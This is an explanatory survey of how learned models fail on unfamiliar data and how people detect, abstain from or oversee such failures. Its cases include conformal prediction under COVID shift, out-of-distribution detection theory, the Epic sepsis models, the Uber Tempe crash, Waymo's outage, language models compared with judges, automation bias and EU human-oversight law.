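*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) used the COVID-19 pandemic to test conformal prediction on a real change. Models for eight supply-chain tasks were trained on data from before February 2020 and tested on data from after July. The target was 90% coverage, but coverage on the test data ranged from 12% to 100%.

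Standard detectors flagged a change in all eight tasks, but their readings were almost unrelated to how much coverage fell, so a company using them would have had little indication of which failures were most serious. In the worst cases, the models had become more confident, so a company that watched only for low confidence would have missed them.

How much a model relied on its most important feature was a better guide, with a correlation of 0.83 with the loss of coverage. One task was an exception, though, as its model relied heavily on one feature and lost only 0.1 points of coverage. These models combined many decision trees. For small neural networks the correlation was only 0.43, so the measure may not be much use for them.

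### When detection cannot be learned

Any detector that learns from familiar cases alone is also limited in what it can learn. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, study a learner that sees only familiar (in-distribution) examples and must later tell familiar cases from novel ones. They call detection learnable if the learner's error approaches the lowest its class of rules allows as the number of examples grows. This must hold for every combination of familiar and novel cases under consideration.

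If familiar and novel cases can occur in any combination, a system cannot learn to detect the novel ones. One reason is that the two can overlap. Suppose apples with brown patches appear in 10% of familiar photographs and 50% of novel ones. If 1% of all photographs are novel, a photograph of such an apple is about 20 times as likely to be familiar as novel, so the detector should treat it as familiar. If half are novel, it is five times as likely to be novel, so the detector should flag it. The training examples include no novel cases, so the detector cannot learn from them what share of photographs is novel.

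Even when familiar and novel cases do not overlap, Fang and colleagues prove that detection remains unlearnable for typical neural networks if there are infinitely many possible inputs. A finite sample leaves gaps between the examples, where novel cases may lie. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that the problem persists even if the learner can use any rule and the number of examples it needs can vary without limit from one situation to another.

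Several restrictions make detection learnable again:

- There are only finitely many possible inputs, none of them both familiar and novel, and the network is large enough. Digital images technically meet the first condition, but a colour image of just 32 by 32 pixels has about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible versions.
- The learner faces only finitely many possible training distributions, and for each of them a single rule does nearly as well as possible on the familiar cases and on every kind of novel case under consideration.
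- Every novel case is at least some minimum distance from all familiar ones. If the inputs are also confined to a bounded region, measuring the distance to the nearest training examples works.
- Familiar and novel cases don't overlap, and the probability of at least one of the two groups varies smoothly from place to place. Garov and Chaudhuri added this condition.

A minimum distance between familiar and novel cases is plausible when a system trained on handwritten digits receives photographs of animals, and many benchmarks are like this. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do well because the benchmarks have such helpful properties. The half-eaten apple has no such distance from an ordinary one. Fang and colleagues regard the question as open for novel cases that resemble familiar ones.

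Scoring detectors differently does not remove the problem. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove similar results for a measure based only on whether the detector ranks familiar cases above novel ones. They conclude that engineers should design different detectors for different situations rather than expect one to work in all of them.

### A hundred novel cases in a million

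Even a good detector has trouble when novel cases are rare. Suppose a system handles 1,000,000 cases, of which 100 are novel. The detector catches 95% of the novel cases and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

| | Novel | Familiar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 49,995 | 50,090 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 949,905 | 949,910 |

Only 0.2% of the flagged cases are novel. At two minutes per case, reviewing them all would take a person about 1,670 hours, or nearly 18 hours for every novel case found. That may be worthwhile if a missed case could kill someone, provided the reviewers stay attentive. The detector is still informative, since an unflagged case has about a 1 in 190,000 chance of being novel, compared with 1 in 10,000 before screening.

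For half the flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about one familiar case in 10,500. Conformal prediction can enforce such a limit if its score measures how unusual an input is without using the input's label. With n calibration cases, the lowest limit it can enforce while still being able to flag anything is 1/(n + 1). That is 1% with 99 cases, and a limit of one in 10,500 requires more than 10,000 cases.

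Angelopoulos and Bates also make clear that the guarantee covers only false alarms, not how many novel cases the detector will catch. The 95% in the example would have to come from tests on novel cases already collected, and the next kind of novel case might be harder to detect.

### Abstention by language models

A language model can abstain in words, for example by answering "I don't know", but its training may discourage this. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, which is more than abstaining scores. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most of the tests developers use reward guessing in this way. If a wrong answer instead lost four points, answering would score more on average than abstaining only when the chance of being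 right was above 80%.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues trained models to estimate the probability that they could answer a question. The estimates were good on the kinds of question used in training and partly carried over to other kinds, but the models had difficulty giving accurate probabilities on new tasks. A system that relies on such estimates to detect novelty would therefore be least reliable when a case is new.

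*AbstentionBench* (2025), by Kirichenko and colleagues, tested 20 leading models on 20 collections of questions. The models should have declined to answer many of the questions because they had false premises, lacked necessary information or had no known answer. Larger models were hardly better at this, and additional training in reasoning made abstention 24% worse on average. Developers have since replaced these models, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. The test also measures something slightly different from recognising novelty, because an unanswerable question can be of a familiar kind, such as a sum with a missing number.

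*C-GRPO* (2026) applies conformal prediction to a Qwen language model with seven billion parameters, trained and calibrated on school maths problems with a coverage target of 88%. It reports that coverage stayed above the theoretical lower limit on increasingly different questions, including very hard science questions. That limit falls as the questions become less like the calibration set, so coverage above it may still be well short of 88%. The experiment also did not measure whether the model declined questions it would have got wrong.

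### Keeping several hypotheses at test time

A system can adapt to unfamiliar inputs instead of abstaining. In test-time adaptation, the computer adjusts some of a model's weights as inputs arrive, without being given the right answers. Many methods do this by lowering entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probabilities. With two labels, a 50–50 split has an entropy of 0.69 and a 99–1 split has 0.06. Lowering entropy makes a model more confident, but not necessarily more accurate.

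In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran an existing method of this kind five times on heavily blurred photographs, changing only the random seed.

| Final entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.241 | 34.6% |
| 0.244 | 37.5% |
| 0.245 | 41.8% |
| 0.247 | 45.1% |
| 0.249 | 32.9% |

The runs had nearly the same entropy, but their accuracies differed by up to 12 points. Choosing the run with the lowest entropy would have given a below-average result. The adaptation that follows training is therefore underspecified too.

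In July 2026, Shamsi and colleagues proposed a method that adapts several copies of the network's normalisation layers, a small part of the network that rescales the numbers passing through it. A penalty discourages the copies from becoming too similar, and the system combines their outputs. The most effective penalty made the copies respond to different changes in the input. Shamsi and colleagues report improvements of between 1% and 4% over existing methods, depending on the test.

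They also found that copies adapted independently tended to converge on similar solutions, which is another reason not to treat agreement between them as proof that a case is familiar. Their method makes better use of uncertainty about which rule to follow, but it still chooses among the existing labels and cannot abstain.

### Predicting failure during training

An engineer might also look for warning signs before a model is in use. *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics* (Monin, October 2026) tested whether a model's training can show that it is about to start relying on a shortcut. Small image networks learned to separate the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Every training image had a coloured pixel in one corner that revealed the answer. In many runs, accuracy on images without the pixel at first rose along with training accuracy, and a lasting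 gap between the two opened only later.

Monin trained a simple predictor to tell whether a gap of more than five percentage points would open within the next 200 training steps. It used nine quantities from the previous 100 steps, including the loss, the model's confidence and the size of the weight changes, but no results on clean images. On a test with equal numbers of moments shortly before the gap and well before it, the predictor was right 74% of the time. A predictor given only how long training had run was right 50% of the time, the same as guessing.

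The predictor needed the recent history to avoid false warnings. In runs where no gap appeared, the full predictor gave false warnings at about 3% of the moments tested, while a version that used only the current values gave them at 75% to 82%. In real training, a larger share of the warnings would still be false than in the balanced test, because the 200 steps before a gap are a small part of a run that can last 12,000 steps.

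The predictor's accuracy fell to 58% on a different type of network. A version that used only measures of confidence and entropy reached 65%, while one based on weights and slopes got 38%, which is worse than guessing. Monin used a single artificial shortcut that always matched the answer, and does not claim that the same signs would work for larger models or other changes in the data. An engineer could use this kind of warning to decide to stop and test a model before a hospital installs it, but could not use it to identify which patient the model's rule would fail for.

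## Automated decisions in medicine, driving and law

Medicine offers some of the best-documented cases of learned rules being applied to people unlike those in their training data. Many US health systems install sepsis prediction tools without first testing them on their own patients, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). Most of the cases in medicine and driving were fairly ordinary. They involved patients in a different hospital, a woman crossing a road away from a crosswalk, and traffic lights without power.

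### A sepsis alarm that followed the doctors

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software, released a model that repeatedly scored each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. The model was a weighted sum of facts from the patient's record. It was much simpler than a neural network, but its weights, like a neural network's, came from fitting past examples, in this case from three healthcare organisations.

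Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 stays in their own hospital. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random patient with sepsis has a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The result was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents, as Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reported. At the hospital's alert threshold, the counts were:

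| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |

The model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, and 88% of its alerts were false. It flagged only 183 of the patients an alert could have helped most, those with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had counted a case as sepsis if the hospital billed it as sepsis, and dated its onset from when a clinician stepped in, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had learned to predict the sepsis that doctors recognised, at the time they recognised it. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong under its own definition, but he thought the definition was of little use to a hospital.

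The model's inputs also included antibiotic orders, which, much like the ink around a mole, show that a doctor already suspects something. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much the model depended on such signs. They scored it three times on 77,582 stays at the same hospital, each time discarding more of its later predictions.

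| Predictions included | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Signs of treatment included antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures and blood tests for lactate. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these came before the patient met the formal criteria. When the researchers removed the predictions that followed such signs, the model did slightly worse than guessing. Part of this drop would probably occur with any model, because a patient's record contains less information early in a stay. The figures also come from one hospital, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside evaluations of the model ranged from 0.47 to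 0.83.

### The second version in four health systems

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and each hospital can adjust it using data from its own past patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that Epic also replaced the billing codes with Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that requires a suspected infection and signs of organ damage.

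Wong and colleagues studied this version across 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had adjusted it beforehand. To compare them, the researchers chose a threshold for each that would catch 60% of the sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
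| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The old version, running silently on the same patients, had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84, and the new one performed better at every site. The new version remained useful, with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors had shown signs of suspecting sepsis. Epic changed the definition, the type of model and the local adjustment together, so the comparison can't show which change helped most.

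Local testing still matters. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37 instead of 14, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. The model did worst at the two sites made up only of specialist referral centres, where patients are more complex and sepsis more often begins after admission. Staff at the four sites would also have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

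The last row of the table covers patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet. Epic advises hospitals to ignore the model's scores for these patients, which is a simple form of abstention. At Michigan, this left almost a third of sepsis cases without a reliable score.

The target under the new definition still depends on doctors' decisions. Sepsis-3, as hospitals extract it from records, counts an infection as suspected only if someone ordered both cultures and antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody noticed would be labelled healthy, and a model that correctly predicted sepsis would score lower for it. The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives. In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version and more than 100 were still using the old one.

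### Building in what doctors expect

Cancer specialists expect a man with a more advanced prostate tumour to have a lower chance of survival, all else being equal. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), Vallon, Overman and colleagues found that models trained on data from tens of thousands of patients sometimes predicted a higher chance of surviving ten years when the cancer stage was worse. Two types of model trained on the same data made different errors.

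The researchers asked five clinicians which features should always lower survival, and settled on nine, including age, tumour stage and the level of PSA, a protein in the blood. They then retrained a model made of decision trees so that raising any of these features could never raise the predicted survival. The AUC was 0.77 both with and without this constraint, although the two models gave noticeably different predictions.

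D'Amour and colleagues described this situation, in which engineers can meet an extra requirement without losing held-out accuracy. The constraints also hold for combinations of features that no training patient had, which a stress test on existing patients can't guarantee. But the constraints have to be true, and performance fell when the researchers imposed ones that contradicted clinical knowledge.

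Doctors may find it hard to spot such faults one patient at a time. In one experiment, six clinicians each looked at 36 patients, comparing charts of what had driven the constrained and unconstrained models' predictions and choosing the chart that made more sense. The odds of choosing the constrained model rose by about a third for each unit of difference between the two charts. The effect was modest, and the experiment was small and did not test whether the constraints would improve treatment.

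### A pedestrian outside a crosswalk

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing how it classified her (US National Transportation Safety Board, 2019, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*).

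| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or other, alternating | Stationary, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The car was travelling at about 44 miles an hour, or 20 metres a second, and was some 110 metres away when it first detected her. It could have stopped within roughly 30 metres by braking hard.

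Uber's software was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it changed its classification of the object, it also discarded the object's earlier positions when predicting its path. Those positions would have shown something moving steadily across the road. When the software finally identified a danger, it delayed braking for one second. Uber's engineers had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake for no reason. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles an hour.

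The unreliable learned classifier was thus only part of the problem, since people had written the rules about who crosses where, what data to keep and when to brake. A better classifier would have helped, but so would keeping the object's past positions, because the car had to avoid whatever was crossing the road, whether or not the system could identify it.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in braking system and was relying on a human operator, who was looking at her phone. The Safety Board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and said that Uber had done too little to prevent operators from becoming complacent. Uber later removed the one-second delay, kept an object's history when its classification changed, left Volvo's system on and put a second person in each test car.

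### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

Waymo designed its driverless taxis to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff. On 20 December 2025, a large power cut in San Francisco knocked out many signals at once. Waymo (2025) reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests for confirmation arrived faster than staff could answer them. Cars stopped and waited, which added to the congestion, and the company suspended its service.

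Single dark signals were familiar, but hundreds at once were a new case. Suppose the staff can answer 40 requests a minute and normally receive five. If a power cut raises the number of requests to 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute, and after ten minutes a newly stopped car has to wait five minutes for an answer. Passing difficult cases to people is a sensible way to abstain only if the cases don't all arrive together, but new conditions tend to affect a whole fleet at once.

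Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively, and would revise its rules on when they should request help. The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses the service, said it was looking into the incident.

The fleet's overall record is much better than either incident might suggest. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) estimated that the cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Serious crashes are rare, so the first figure could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 99%. The study covered too few miles for a useful comparison of deaths, because at the US rate of about 1.3 road deaths per 100 million miles, fewer than one would be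 expected over that distance.

The researchers worked for Waymo, although the company publishes much of its crash data for others to check. A more basic limitation is that crash rates mostly reflect ordinary driving and leave out failures such as a car blocking a junction for ten minutes without hitting anything. A city could reasonably welcome the cars for their safety and still require a plan for the next power cut.

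### Language models and federal judges

In law, *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) gave language models the same appeal from a war-crimes conviction that US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The experimenters varied whether the defendant was sympathetic, which should not have mattered legally, and whether precedent supported the conviction or went against it.

The judges' decisions depended on the defendant, and precedent had little effect on them. OpenAI's GPT-4o followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant was, much as law students had done in another run of the experiment. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model decide more like the judges, but none worked.

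The follow-up study, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), used a car accident case in which the court had to decide which state's law applied. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while the 61 federal judges in the original study reached it 52% of the time. On this evidence, anyone who wants settled law applied consistently has good reason to prefer the model.

The experiments are less informative about new cases. The researchers could mark answers as correct only because the answers were already in the law, and both test cases involved questions that legal textbooks cover. The experiments also can't show whether a judge who departs from a rule because it would be unjust to a particular defendant is exercising what Aristotle called equity or is simply biased.

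Simon Chesterman explains in *All Rise for the Honourable Robot Judge?* (2023, with Bennett Moses and Pagallo) that people tend to settle when the outcome is obvious, so the disputes that reach a judge are disproportionately those with uncertain outcomes. He also reports that Chinese developers shelved an early attempt to train computers on murder cases because there were too few cases and their facts varied too much.

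### Decisions that need someone to answer for them

Chesterman would let machines make many legal decisions. A speed camera can apply a speed limit because the rule and the facts are both clear. But negligence depends on what a reasonable person would have done, and a programmer who reduced it to a formula would be taking over the judge's job. A system that learns from past judgments doesn't need someone to write the formula, but he thinks it replaces deciding a case with predicting how a court would decide it, which he compares to forecasting the weather.

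Like Tasioulas, he would still object if the predictions were perfect, because he thinks legal authority depends on having a person who can answer for each use of discretion. He considers it illegitimate for a judge to rely on an opaque system in sentencing, even if the sentence is right. He would therefore keep for people the questions where the law leaves a real choice and the public needs to know whom to hold responsible.

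Lyria Bennett Moses, in a reply published with the article, shows that legislators can move that boundary. If a law made car manufacturers liable only when their software failed certain specified tests, a computer could decide liability from the code and its records. The legislature would have made the judgment in advance, and would have to make a new one when a car caused harm in a way the tests did not cover.

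### Formulas, experts and broken legs

People make poor predictions in many ordinary cases too. In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, Grove and colleagues (2000) combined 136 studies that compared experts with simple statistical formulas, mostly in medicine and psychology. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They did clearly better than the experts in a third to a half of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, and the experts did clearly better in at most 16%.

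The psychologist Paul Meehl, who began this line of research in the 1950s, also described the best-known exception. A formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday night, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows this should ignore the formula, because it has no input for broken legs.

Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989) concluded in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions. Suppose a formula for a yes-or-no question faces 1,000 cases. It is wrong in 20 exceptional cases and right in 80% of the rest. An expert spots all 20 exceptions but also overrules the formula in 100 ordinary cases. She gains 20 right answers from the exceptions but loses a net 60 in the ordinary cases, where she turns 80 right answers into wrong ones and 20 wrong answers into right ones. Overall, she gets 40 fewer right answers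 than the formula. She would do better than the formula only if she overruled it in no more than 33 ordinary cases.

This research strongly supports formulas for recurring kinds of cases, because researchers need many known outcomes to compare formulas with human judgement. For the same reason, it contains little evidence about which does better in a case without precedent.

### Trusting a machine too much

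The Tempe operator's inattention is an example of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested for it in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, using a simple flight simulator. Volunteers with only ordinary instruments responded to 97% of certain events. Those who also had a computer aid responded to only 59% of the same events when the aid failed to announce them, although their instruments still showed the events.

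Experience partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made some of them wrong on purpose.

| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
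| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The three groups performed about equally well when the suggestions were correct, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would not have noticed how much its safety depended on experienced staff.

People also have to decide which tasks to give a machine, usually after seeing only a little of its work. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected almost 19,000 examples of how people judge a language model's ability from an answer they have seen. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise their estimate. When the pairs of questions were chosen at random, most people kept their original estimate. The revisions people did make were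 regular enough for a small language model to predict, and wrong answers led to more of them than right answers did.

Someone who can do calculus can usually add, so with people it is reasonably safe to infer a simpler skill from a harder one. This inference may not hold for language models. One model in the study answered an economics question correctly and then failed at basic arithmetic.

A more capable model can therefore give its users worse results. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and its user gives it only arithmetic. A second model can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not elementary calculus. Its user sees it solve an advanced problem and then gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of problem. The first model is right every time, while the second is right two thirds of the time.

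Vafa and colleagues tested eight language models for this effect. If failing to use a correct answer carries a loss of 1 and using a wrong one a loss of α, a person should use an answer when they think its probability of being right is at least α/(1 + α). This threshold is 50% when α = 1 and 99% when α = 99. Of the eight models, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best at the 50% threshold (score 0.569) and worst at the 99% threshold (0.379). But all eight scores at the 99% threshold lay between 0.379 and 0.392, so the reversal was small. The models are now old, and people may since have learned what to expect. The study still gives a reason to test a model on the actual task, even if it has done well on a harder one.

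### Human oversight in EU law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that help courts interpret facts and apply the law, systems that assess people's creditworthiness, and AI in many medical devices. Self-driving cars mostly come under separate rules for approving vehicles.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice unexpected behaviour, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act's introductory text adds that in courts, a human must make the final decision.

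These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as courts and credit, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported the postponement in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation has restricted decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Where the law allows such a decision because of a contract or the person's consent, the person can contest it, give their side and ask for a human to intervene. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. A bank therefore can't avoid the rule just by having an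 employee approve decisions based on the score.
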